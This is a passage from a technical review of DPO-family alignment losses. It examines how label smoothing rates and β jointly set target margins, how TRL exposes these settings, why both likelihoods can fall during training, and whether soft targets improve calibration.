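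A third option is to judge the responses each trained model writes. Liang and colleagues picked their settings by comparing generated responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. For cDPO they tried ε = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and reported only the best. At 0.5 the loss has its minimum at a margin of zero and the label has no effect, so only two of the values were useful. Across two datasets and five noise levels, the tuned cDPO had a higher win rate than DPO in only two of ten cases. cDPO becomes DPO as ε approaches zero, so a search that included smaller values should have at least come close to matching DPO. Part of the gap may be noise in the judging, but the result suggests that even 0.1 was often too high for the β they used.

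The loss formula in their appendix also gives the recorded label a weight of ε and the reversed label 1 − ε, so anyone who copies it with ε = 0.1 will train mainly on reversed labels. The two weights were probably swapped by accident, since the gradient printed below the formula has the usual form.

### Why ε and β have to be chosen together

cDPO stops pushing on a pair when the log-ratio gap reaches

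log((1 − ε)/ε) / β.

Many combinations of ε and β give the same target gap. For example, the gap is 22 nats with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, and also with ε = 0.3 and β = 0.039. A value of ε that worked well in one study is therefore of little use without the β used with it.

The runs by Liang and colleagues illustrate this. They first found the best β for DPO, which was 0.5 on TL;DR and 0.1 on a dialogue dataset, and then tuned ε with β fixed at that value. On TL;DR, ε = 0.1 and 0.3 gave target gaps of only 4.4 and 1.7 nats, compared with 22 and 8.5 on the dialogue data. DPO can work well at β = 0.5 because its margins have no upper limit, but the same β keeps cDPO close to its reference policy. A fairer test would tune β and ε together, which would take more compute. Luo and colleagues report about 3.2 hours for a two-pass run of their own method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using one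 RTX 4090, and say that the method needs almost no more compute than DPO. At that rate, testing every combination of five ε values and three β values would take about 48 hours.

Combinations with the same target gap still differ in how strong the gradient is before the model reaches that gap. The table compares four of them. The last two columns give the gradient weight as a fraction of its value at the start of training, which removes most of the difference in scale that an optimizer such as Adam would cancel anyway.

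| ε | β | Weight at half the target gap | Weight at twice the target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.209 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.48 | −0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.50 | −0.98 |

Together, ε and β set both the stopping point and how strictly the loss enforces it. With a small ε and a large β, the push fades early and the loss hardly pulls back pairs that overshoot. With a large ε and a small β, the weight falls in nearly a straight line and reaches about −1 at twice the target, as in IPO. cDPO approaches IPO as ε approaches one half while β shrinks to keep the gap fixed.

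Errors in the estimated flip rate lead to errors in the target gap. The agreement formula gives flip rates of 14% and 31%, which produce gaps of 18 and 8 nats at β = 0.1. Using the plain disagreement rates from the same data, 24% and 43%, as flip rates produces gaps of 12 and 3 nats. Targets based on the same agreement measurements can therefore differ by a factor of six.

### What libraries do with the setting

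Version 0.9.4 of TRL, an open-source library for fine-tuning language models, uses one argument, label_smoothing, for both cDPO and rDPO. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, lists a default of 0 and a range from 0 to 0.5. A positive value gives cDPO under the default loss and rDPO under the loss type "robust". Switching the loss type therefore reverses the argument's effect, since rDPO amounts to smoothing at a negative rate.

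Hugging Face's newer *DPO Trainer* documentation, as of August 2026 (latest stable release 1.10.0), keeps the smoothing argument and its default of 0 but describes it for only two loss types.

| Loss type | Meaning of label_smoothing | Documented values |
|---|---|---|
| default ("sigmoid") | cDPO in version 0.9.4; not described in the newer documentation | 0 to 0.5 in version 0.9.4 |
| "robust" | assumed flip rate in rDPO | from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5; typically 0.1 |
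| "exo_pair" | smoothing constant in EXO | above 0; 0.001 recommended |

The smoothing rate for "robust" is limited to 0.5 because rDPO divides by 1 − 2ε, which is zero at that value. EXO measures the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the model's probabilities to the target. This divergence is infinite if the target gives the rejected response zero probability, so the loss needs a positive smoothing rate. At a rate of 0.001, the target margin is 6.9 after multiplying by β, or 69 nats before, with TRL's default β of 0.1.

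The default is 0, so a user who selects "robust" and leaves label_smoothing unchanged gets plain DPO. The newer documentation doesn't make clear whether a positive value still gives cDPO under the default loss. A quick test is to train briefly with label_smoothing at 0.4. The cDPO loss can't average less than 0.673 at that setting, so a training loss well below 0.673 means the smoothing has no effect.

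The configuration also has an argument called label_smoothing_factor, which belongs to Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer and does not set the flip rate. When the loss type is "ipo", the argument beta sets IPO's τ, so reusing a β value from DPO changes the target gap without any warning.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

A wrong ε affects the two losses very differently. Suppose a pair has many labels, 90% of annotators prefer the first response (a true margin of 2.20), and 10% of labels are flipped at random. The table shows the margin each loss produces.

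| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 0.18 | 0.87 | infinite |

cDPO moves gradually away from the true margin as ε rises, and the correct flip rate has no special status. rDPO's errors are lopsided. Guessing 0.05 too low costs 0.4 units of margin, guessing 0.05 too high costs 0.9, and guessing 0.08 too high removes the finite target altogether.

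Estimates of the flip rate based on annotator agreement tend to be too high, which is the more harmful error. If 90% of annotators prefer the first response and 5% of labels are flipped, 86% of the labels favour it and two annotators agree 76% of the time. The agreement formula then gives a flip rate of 14%. With that ε, rDPO corrects for all the disagreement as if it came from flips, so it learns a preference of 100%, which no finite margin can represent.

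In simulations, Luo and colleagues show the harm of assuming flips that aren't there. They used the clean validation labels to choose ε from grids of three to seven values. The table gives the error in the fitted parameters at each flip rate, as a share of the true parameters' length.

| Actual flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.445 | 0.311 |
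| 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 0.2 | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.289 |
| 0.3 | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.404 |
| 0.4 | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.634 |

On clean labels, rDPO's error was 2.7 times DPO's, even with the best ε in the tuning grid. Luo and colleagues say this happened because the methods assume a positive flip rate, so the grids evidently did not include zero. At a flip rate of 10%, rDPO had a much smaller error than DPO. Linear interpolation suggests that the two errors would be equal at a flip rate near 7%, but the simulations did not test any rate between 0 and 10%. cDPO was worse than DPO at every flip rate, as the averaged calculation predicts.

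A wrong ε hardly affected which preferences the models learned. Luo and colleagues also made the label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, which pulls the fitted parameters away from the true ones. At a flip rate of 20%, the angle between the fitted and true parameters was 0.424 radians for DPO, 0.424 for cDPO and 0.427 for rDPO.

There is much less evidence for language models. In every cDPO and rDPO run, Luo and colleagues set ε to the share of labels they had reversed, so these runs don't show what happens when ε is far off. Liang and colleagues reported only the best ε, so readers can't tell how much worse the other values were.

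## Does a finite margin keep the policy close to its starting point?

ε and β set the log-ratio gap at which cDPO stops training on a pair. A finite gap limits how strongly the policy can come to prefer one rated response to the other. It doesn't limit how far the probabilities of both responses can rise or fall together, or how far the probabilities of responses outside the data can change.

### The case for a finite target

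Azar and colleagues argued for a finite target margin when they introduced IPO. When all the labels on a pair agree, DPO's target margin is infinite at any β. The ideal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, even when β is large enough that the KL penalty should keep the policy near its reference.

IPO's finite target avoids this. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that this protection comes from the soft target, not from IPO's squared error, so cDPO has it too.

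Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy with three possible responses, A, B and C, and no prompt. The data compared each pair once, with A preferred to both B and C, and B preferred to C. They trained with Adam for 18,000 steps, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and varied τ, which serves as β in their DPO runs. The DPO policy put all its probability on A at every τ, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the reference policy when the regularization was strong.

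The tests did not include cDPO, but its ideal policy on the same data is easy to calculate. The table gives the final probability of A, starting from a reference policy that gives each response one third. The KL divergence from the reference is in brackets, in nats. Its largest possible value is 1.10.

| β or τ | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (1.10) | 0.39 (0.01) | 0.34 (0.00) |
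| 1 | 1 (1.10) | 0.81 (0.53) | 0.45 (0.04) |
| 0.1 | 1 (1.10) | above 0.999 (1.10) | 0.96 (0.94) |

With a finite target, β again affects how far the policy moves from its reference, and a large enough β keeps it close. But at β = 0.1, cDPO's policy is practically deterministic, because on a problem this small a 22-nat target gap allows as much drift as an infinite one.

The DPO column shows the policy at the end of very long training. With nine pairs in each step, Azar and colleagues showed each of their three pairs to the policy about 54,000 times. A language model usually sees each pair a few times, so the experiment shows the direction in which DPO moves the policy but greatly overstates how far it moves.

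Their other two experiments are weaker evidence. One concerned a response that never wins a comparison, which is common in real data because most responses appear only once. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove the probability of such a response, C, to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it gradually. But the dataset they print compares only A and B, with each beating the other, so neither loss involves C. The result would follow if the data also contained a pair in which A beat C. IPO would then leave C with a probability of 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1.

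In the last experiment, three of the four responses beat one another in a cycle, and the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. According to Azar and colleagues, IPO favoured the fourth response at τ = 0.1, whereas DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99% of the time. They add that DPO failed to move closer to the reference as τ grew. Neither DPO result follows from the preferences they print. All of DPO's fitted rewards are finite on such data, so a larger τ brings its ideal policy closer to the reference. When every pair is equally common, those rewards also rank the responses by average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth response and 50% for the first. A small sample of labels, in which some pairs happened to be unanimous, might explain the discrepancy.

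A finite gap would limit how far the whole policy could move if the data compared every pair of responses. Suppose no two responses have log-ratios that differ by more than G. Probabilities sum to one, so the log-ratios can't all be positive or all be negative. Each must therefore lie between −G and G, and the KL divergence can't exceed G nats. Preference data falls far short of this, since it usually compares only two of the enormous number of possible responses to a prompt.

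### What the gap leaves free

Many different changes in the two probabilities produce the same gap. A pair meets the 22-nat target (ε = 0.1, β = 0.1) if the chosen response gains 17 nats and the rejected one loses 5, but also if the chosen response loses 5 nats and the rejected one loses 27. The margin, loss and gradient weight are the same in both cases, but in the second the chosen response keeps less than 1% of its original probability.

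Azar and colleagues give a small example of this in an appendix. The reference policy gives equal probability to three responses, and the data compares only the first two. IPO's loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities and nothing else. If the first response always wins and τ = 0.1, that ratio is 148. A policy that gives the three responses 66%, 0.4% and 33% has the right ratio, and so does one that gives them 1%, 0.007% and 99%. This is why IPO's proof of a unique solution needs data that covers every response.

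Asadi and colleagues work through an example of cDPO with ε = 1/11, β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one. At the target, the chosen response must be 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Final probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this and make both responses more probable than before. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00005 also satisfy it but make both far less probable. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which would give a ratio of 5.) The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which limits how far they can rise, but they can keep falling toward zero while maintaining the target ratio.

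The problem has been called under-specified, since each pair gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. Stopping DPO early doesn't help, because it sets a finite gap in much the same way as a soft label does.

### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO's derivation starts with a KL penalty on the whole policy, but this does not show that its loss discourages such movements, because Asadi and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from a much weaker penalty. The KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, and they keep only the terms for responses in the data. For any two rated responses, the best policy under this partial penalty still satisfies h = r(y_c) − r(y_r), the only relation that the DPO loss uses.

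The two penalties lead to very different policies. Under the partial one, moving probability to unrated responses costs nothing, so all the spare probability goes to the unrated response with the highest reward. If that reward is r̂, each rated response ends at

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − r̂)/β − 1),

except when the rated responses are so much better that they take all the probability. A rated response can therefore gain probability only if its reward exceeds that of every unrated response by at least β. If some unrated response is equally good, even the chosen response keeps at most 1/e of its original probability, or 37%. A prompt that has thousands of reasonable answers will usually have an unrated one as good as the chosen one.

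This result describes what the loss permits. Training on pairs never computes r̂, and how the network generalizes determines which unrated text gains probability. Asadi and colleagues say it is not yet clear what kinds of responses become more probable.

The gradient explains more directly why both log-probabilities can fall. One small step on a pair moves the parameters along ∇ log π(y_c) − ∇ log π(y_r). Let a be the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, b the squared length of the rejected response's gradient, and c the inner product of the two, which tends to be large when the responses share much of their wording. The step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to a − c, and the rejected response's in proportion to c − b. With a = 1, b = 1.73 and c = 1.11, the changes are −0.11 and −0.62. The gap grows by 0.51, as the loss requires, but both responses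 become less probable. If the gradients kept these values throughout training, the chosen response would have lost about 5 nats and the rejected one about 27 by the time the gap reached 22.

cDPO multiplies this step by a smaller weight than DPO does, but the direction stays the same. A finite target therefore limits the fall on a single pair without preventing it. In the example, a long DPO run that reached a gap of 60 nats would lower the chosen response by 13 nats, compared with 5 for cDPO. Updates for other pairs are a separate cause of drift. They can lower both responses of a pair by the same amount, which leaves its gap unchanged, so cDPO's weight on that pair stays at zero while its responses keep losing probability.

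### A second constraint on each pair

The method that Asadi and colleagues propose, which they first called C-3DPO and later C2-DPO, supplies the missing equation. It asks for

φ(π(y_c)) + φ(π(y_r)) = φ(π_ref(y_c)) + φ(π_ref(y_r)),

where φ is a function that always increases or always decreases. The right-hand side stays fixed during training, so the two responses can't both rise or both fall. Asadi and colleagues prove that, for any positive target gap, the chosen response must then end above its reference probability and the rejected one below it.

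The choice of φ determines how a 22-nat gap is split between the two responses. If φ is the logarithm, the two log-ratios must sum to zero, so the chosen response gains 11 nats and the rejected one loses 11. If φ leaves the probability as it is, the sum of the two probabilities stays constant, so the chosen response can gain only as much probability as the rejected one loses. When both start out equally probable, the chosen response can at most double its probability, a gain of 0.7 nats, and the rejected one has to fall by the remaining 21.3 nats.

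In practice, the method adds a penalty to the DPO loss instead of enforcing the equation exactly. In its logarithmic form with a squared error, the penalty is λ times the square of the sum of the two log-ratios, and λ is 0.0002 in the experiments. Even this small value can be effective. If the log-ratio is −5 for the chosen response and −27 for the rejected one, the penalty's gradient pushes both log-probabilities up with a strength of 0.0128. The DPO loss at β = 0.1 pushes the chosen one up and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.01, so the two gradients together raise both.

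Asadi and colleagues tested four versions of the method, combining each choice of φ with a squared or an absolute error. They aligned the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B-SFT on about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare its answers with those of a DPO model on 200 held-out prompts. All four versions beat DPO on average over ten random seeds, and the logarithmic ones did best. The logarithmic constraint also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model. A win rate from 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and repeated runs on the same prompts remove only part of that error, so the ranking of the four versions is less certain than the finding that they all beat DPO.

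These tests added the penalty to plain DPO, whose gap has no finite target. The penalty can be combined with any loss of this family, and with cDPO it would give both log-ratios a finite target. Other methods that Asadi and colleagues describe also act on the individual log-ratios:

- DPOP adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability has fallen below its reference value.
- Cal-DPO adds squared errors that pull the reward DPO implicitly assigns towards 1/2 for the chosen response and −1/2 for the rejected one.
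- SPPO uses only those squared errors and drops the DPO loss. Its target margin is therefore 1, which corresponds to a flip rate of 27%.

Even two constraints per pair do not restrict most of the policy. A 300-token response may have a probability of about e^−300 under the reference policy, so the two rated responses make up a negligible share of the total probability. Fixing their probabilities can limit drift elsewhere only if the network treats similar text similarly.

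### What happens to likelihoods in training

The joint fall also occurs in trained language models. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared response probabilities on test data before and after DPO. Some responses became more probable, but the average log-probability fell for both chosen and rejected responses. Memorization of individual training pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the test pairs were not in the training set.

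*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* has the best comparison of losses. It tracked the log-ratios of both responses and the estimated reward gap during training, using the small language model PaLM 2-XS and two datasets, one of everyday plans and one of conversations that test harmlessness. On both datasets, DPO pushed both log-ratios down hard and kept widening the reward gap. cDPO pushed the log-ratios down less, and GDPO, the paper's own loss, widened the gap only modestly.

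This agrees with the gradient argument, in which a finite target reduces the joint fall but doesn't remove it. But the comparison probably overstates how much ordinary cDPO would restrain the policy. The cDPO runs used soft labels from a judge model, many of them between 0.7 and 0.9, which correspond to target margins between 0.85 and 2.2. A uniform smoothing rate of 0.05 gives a target margin of 2.9 and would let the policy move further. GDPO's restraint may also come partly from β. On the planning data, GDPO worked best at β = 0.3 and DPO at β = 0.1, and a larger β requires a smaller log-ratio gap for the same margin.

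These curves cover only rated responses, so they don't show where the lost probability went. KL divergence also covers unrated text, and a developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging their log-ratios, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Two models could have lowered the same rejected response by 27 nats and still have very different KL divergences, because both may be unlikely to write that response. Less drift is useful only if the policy gives up little reward, so a fair test would plot reward against KL for each loss, as Amini and colleagues did for their offsets.

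### β, short runs and other limits

β and the length of the run also limit drift, and every DPO run already has both. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can curb the overfitting they describe.

The table uses the simplified policy from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* to compare these limits with a soft target. It gives the log-ratio gap on a single pair, in nats, after a short run and after one about twenty times as long. All runs use plain gradient steps and the same learning rate.

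| Loss | Gap after 20 time units | Gap after 408 time units |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 29 | 60 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 22 | 37 |
| DPO, β = 0.4 | 14 | 22 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1, β = 0.1 | 20 | 22 |

On the short run, doubling DPO's β has almost the same effect as 10% smoothing. On the long run, β has to be four times as large to match it, and that setting would have held the short run to 14 nats. A larger β or a shorter run slows the growth of the gap, while a soft target sets a level that doesn't depend on run length. Soft targets therefore help most in long runs and on pairs that the network learns individually. In a run of one or two passes, a developer who tunes β may gain little from adding a soft target.

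Early stopping can also be seen as a soft target. A DPO run that stops at a margin of 2.9 has reached the level where cDPO with ε = 0.05 would settle. But early stopping leaves pairs at different margins because easy pairs move faster than hard ones, whereas cDPO pulls all pairs towards the same margin.

None of these settings acts directly on text outside the data. The KL penalty in the pessimistic objective from Fisch and colleagues does, because it covers everything the reference policy would write. For a developer mainly concerned about drift, such a penalty is a better choice than a smaller target margin.

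### When a falling likelihood does no harm

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be correct. Under the ideal RLHF policy, the log-ratio of a response is r(y)/β − log Z, which is negative when r(y) is below β log Z. This threshold is a kind of average reward over the reference policy's responses, weighted towards the best ones. If the chosen response is worse than the reference policy's typical good answer, the ideal policy lowers its probability, and lowers the rejected response's by a larger factor.

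*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* defends the falling likelihoods in its experiments on similar grounds. It argues that a lower probability for the preferred response does not always matter in open-ended tasks like the ones it tested, such as summaries, conversations and plans, in contrast to mathematical reasoning and code generation. It also claims that these open-ended tasks require lower probabilities for both responses, so that the policy can explore text outside the data and find better answers. In its tests, cDPO's likelihoods fell less than DPO's, but cDPO's responses were worse overall. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between fitting preferences and generating text, so the result doesn't establish that the smaller fall caused the worse responses.

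The argument depends on whether the text that gains probability is better than the chosen response. That is plausible for a summary, which can be good in many ways, but much less so for a mathematics problem, where the chosen response may be the only correct solution in the data and most other text is wrong. Azar and colleagues argue that, for safety, the policy should stay close to its reference on responses with little data. A developer can't tell which view is right from the preference pairs, because they contain no ratings of the text that gains probability. The developer can get evidence by sampling new responses from the trained policy and having people or a judge model rate them.

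## Are the model's preference probabilities better calibrated?

A finite target margin limits the model's confidence as well as its drift. If plain DPO makes the model too confident, a soft target should improve calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model trained with DPO has two kinds of probability whose calibration can be checked.

σ(h) is the model's predicted probability that people prefer one response to another. The model has good preference calibration if, among pairs where it gives one response a probability of 0.8, people prefer that response about 80% of the time. The model also gives probabilities to its own answers, such as 0.8 for option B in a multiple-choice question. It has good answer calibration if about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. cDPO sets a target for σ(h) and has no term for whether answers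 are correct, so it can affect answer calibration only indirectly.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and observed frequency, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of responses. On 60 of them it gives its favoured response a probability of about 0.9, and annotators agree on 45, or 75%. On the other 40 it gives about 0.6, and annotators agree on 26, or 65%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but ECE doesn't distinguish between them because it uses the absolute size of each gap.

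A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If the order of the responses is random, a model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning has an ECE of zero, even though it can't tell good responses from bad ones. Wrong labels also distort ECE. *RewardUQ* (2026), which applies ECE to preference probabilities, notes that the true probabilities are unknown in practice and uses observed frequencies instead. If 10% of the test labels are wrong and the true preference is 90%, only 82% of labels will favour the better response, so a model that correctly predicts 90% will look overconfident by 8 percentage points.

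### Overconfidence from single labels

Once a network trained with DPO ranks a single-label pair correctly, only a larger margin can reduce the loss on that pair. Margins on new pairs tend to grow as well, because those pairs resemble the training pairs, while the share ranked correctly levels off.

The table gives the result for a model that ranks 75% of new pairs correctly and has a margin of the same size on all of them.

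| Size of margin | Confidence | ECE | Log loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.16 |

At a margin of 3, the model has a higher log loss than one that always gives 50%, even though it ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly. cDPO with ε = 0.1 would hold the margins near 2.2, which is better but still too confident. The best smoothing rate here is 0.25, the model's error rate on new pairs. This error rate can be much higher than the share of wrong labels, since the model also makes mistakes of its own.

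Kim and colleagues tracked the average margin on UltraFeedback validation pairs while training a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. The margin rose gradually during the first two passes over the data under both DPO and MMPO, their method with a soft target for each pair. In the third pass, DPO's margin jumped, while MMPO's stayed moderate.

### Underconfidence from uniform smoothing

If a pair has many labels, or the network averages over similar pairs, DPO already learns the observed preference rate q. Smoothing moves the model away from q, so that cDPO learns ε + (1 − 2ε)q instead. With ε = 0.1, a real 95% preference becomes 86%. The error is 2ε × |q − 0.5|, which is largest for clear preferences and never exceeds ε.

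The next table compares a network that averages labels to one that memorizes a single label per pair, both after long training with ε = 0.1 on labels that contain no flips. Each entry is the model's probability for its favoured response minus the chance that a new annotator prefers that response, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Share preferring the more popular response | Averaging, DPO | Averaging, cDPO | Memorizing, DPO | Memorizing, cDPO |
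|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.095 | −0.005 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Smoothing therefore improves calibration by about 0.1 if the network memorizes the training labels and worsens it by at most 0.1 if the network averages them. Real networks fall between these cases, and most runs stop long before DPO's probabilities reach 1, so the improvement is usually smaller than in the table. The same ε can improve calibration after many passes over a small dataset and worsen it after a single pass over a large one.

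### When soft labels are themselves calibrated

A separate soft label p̂ for each pair removes the conflict in principle, but the model also learns any error in p̂. If a judge gives 0.95 on pairs where people agree only 80% of the time, a model that fits those labels perfectly is overconfident by 0.15.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* takes its soft labels from a large language model, PaLM 2-L. The judge is given both responses, and its probabilities for the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" are averaged over both orders of the responses to give p̂. On 861 pairs of plans for everyday tasks, the judge and human raters chose the same response 81.3% of the time. This agreement rate alone doesn't show whether p̂ is calibrated. If it were, the judge's confidence in its choices would match the human agreement rate at each level of confidence, and would therefore average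 about 0.81 on those pairs.

MMPO's soft label, σ(γm), depends on the rating difference m and the scaling parameter γ. Kim and colleagues set γ to 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for the 2-billion-parameter model. A one-point rating difference on UltraFeedback therefore gave a soft label of 75% when training the larger model and 90% when training the smaller one. The annotators' preferences can't depend on which model is being trained, so at least one of these labels is a wrong estimate of the real preference rate.

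The choice of γ also makes MMPO's targets fairly mild. Kim and colleagues report that only 35% of the UltraFeedback pairs had a rating difference above 2. At γ = 1.1, the other 65% have soft labels of 0.90 or lower, so for most pairs MMPO restrained the larger model at least as much as cDPO does with ε = 0.1.

### MMPO's calibration results

Kim and colleagues measured preference calibration for two versions of Gemma 7B, one trained with DPO and one with MMPO, both on UltraFeedback. The test pairs came from the Prior Sets of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. These pairs differ from the training pairs because they come from older preference data, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and OpenAI's summaries.

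| | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on Prior Sets | 0.198 | 0.097 |
| Accuracy on Prior Sets | 58.3% | 67.7% |

MMPO halved the expected calibration error (ECE), but it isn't clear how much of this came from lower confidence. Accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points. If a model is overconfident in every bin and its confidence stays the same, a gain of that size lowers ECE by 0.094, which is almost the whole reduction. But DPO was underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others, so the effects of accuracy and confidence are hard to separate. Still, σ(h) was more reliable after MMPO on unfamiliar pairs.

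The study provides less evidence about uniform smoothing. Kim and colleagues also trained cDPO models with ε = 0.1 and 0.2, but reported only the quality of those models' responses. They compared ECE for hard and graded labels, so the ECE of a model trained with one soft target for all pairs might fall between those two results or outside them.

They also give examples from SHP, the Reddit data rated by readers' votes.

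| Votes for chosen and rejected answers | DPO's probability for the chosen answer | MMPO's probability for the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 142 and 140 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 66 and 14 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

On the first two pairs, both models favour the chosen answer, and DPO is far more certain. On the third, DPO gives 0.74 to the answer with fewer votes. MMPO's probabilities on the three close pairs are near the soft labels used in SHP training at γ = 0.3, which are 0.65 for a two-vote difference and 0.57 for a one-vote difference. Four hand-picked pairs can't establish a pattern, though. If votes measure preference at all, even 0.69 is too high for a pair that readers rated almost equally.

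A developer who needs calibrated values of σ(h), for example to filter data, can also correct them after training. Temperature scaling divides every margin by one number, chosen on held-out pairs. In the earlier example with 75% accuracy, dividing a margin of 3 by 2.7 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.75. This is equivalent to computing h with a smaller β after training, so it doesn't change the policy or require choosing ε. But a single divisor moves all probabilities toward 50% or all of them away from it, so it can't fix a model like Kim and colleagues' DPO model, whose errors went in both directions.

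### The Plasma Plan classification test

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* tested σ(h) on Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday goals with step-by-step plans. The training data had about 60,000 pairs, each with one plan by a person and one by PaLM 2-L. After training, the experimenters used σ(h) to predict which plan the judge preferred in three sets of test pairs. The sets compared PaLM 2-L's plans with plans by people, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, respectively.

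All the losses classified the familiar pairs well. DPO was right on 94.0% of them, but its accuracy fell to 61.6% on pairs with GPT-4 and 66.3% on pairs with GPT-3.5. cDPO had the highest average accuracy, and the accuracy of GDPO, the paper's own loss, fell less than DPO's. With 861 test goals, sampling error is below two percentage points, so it can't explain DPO's drop for this model, but the experimenters trained only one model per setting.

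One possible explanation is that a network can classify the training pairs by recognizing a human style of writing, without learning what makes a plan good. Training on hard labels pushes it to become ever more certain of such a cue, whereas training on a soft label of 0.7 teaches it only a small margin for the cue. The test can't confirm this explanation, and the pairs with GPT plans may also be harder because the two plans are closer in quality.

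The experiment measured accuracy, not calibration. Turning σ(h) into a yes-or-no prediction discards how far it is from 0.5, so a model that gave 0.51 to every better plan would score 100% while being badly underconfident. DPO's drop in accuracy would imply overconfidence only if its probabilities stayed high on the GPT pairs, which accuracy doesn't measure. The cDPO models also learned from a soft label for each pair, produced by the same judge that supplied the correct answers for the test. The result is evidence for graded labels but provides little evidence about a uniform ε.

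### Does a better fit to preferences produce worse text?

cDPO was accurate as a classifier, but the same judge rated its plans worse than DPO's. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* attributes this to an objective mismatch. Fitting preference probabilities and generating good text are different tasks, and a loss that does best on one may do worse on the other. The paper's main example is the 100-action problem described earlier, in which cDPO fitted the preferences accurately but its policy peaked at a low-reward action.

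The recovered policy in that problem is proportional to π_data(y) × exp(r(y)), which corresponds to β = 1. Suppose that a poor action is three times as common in the data as a good one, and the good one's reward is higher by 1. With accurate rewards, the good action ends up e/3 = 0.91 times as probable as the poor one, so the poor one stays more likely. The good action becomes more likely if a loss exaggerates the reward difference to 3, which raises the ratio to 6.7, or if the rewards are accurate and β = 0.5, which gives a ratio of 2.5. Under the KL-penalized objective at β = 1, the calibrated policy is the best one, and it looks bad only because choosing the single most likely action ignores the penalty.

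The results also depend on how the labels were made. The experimenters drew 500,000 samples, enough for dozens of comparisons per pair of actions on average. If each label had been drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, DPO would have learned those probabilities too, and its policy would have matched cDPO's. Its policy was very different, which suggests that the better action was always labeled as preferred. The language-model experiments did use labels of this kind, because the experimenters rounded the judge's soft labels to 0 or 1, which removed the noise from the judge's opinion. With one human label per pair, about three in ten labels would go the other way among pairs with a 70% preference, and exaggerating them would be much riskier.

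Three further results limit how far the argument carries over to language models:

- On Plasma Plan, cDPO used the same β as DPO. A smaller β might have let cDPO move further from its reference policy and write better plans.
- When the same experimenters trained on the original response pairs from three standard datasets, cDPO and DPO had similar win rates. Most soft labels there were close to 0.5 or above 0.95. cDPO fell clearly behind only where moderate labels were common, which is also where its margins are smallest compared with DPO's.
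- MMPO uses cDPO's loss with soft labels, and in Kim and colleagues' tests it had better preference calibration than DPO and also wrote better responses.

Accurate preference probabilities don't guarantee good text. The policy also depends on β, the reference policy and how the model samples its responses. None of these results shows that calibration itself is harmful.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

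Answer calibration concerns questions with a correct answer. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured it on multiple-choice questions in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They defined the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters. On 2,000 questions, many of them medical or scientific, three DPO-aligned models had ECEs between 0.16 and 0.20. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports clear overconfidence in a DPO-trained Mistral-7B at medium and high confidence.

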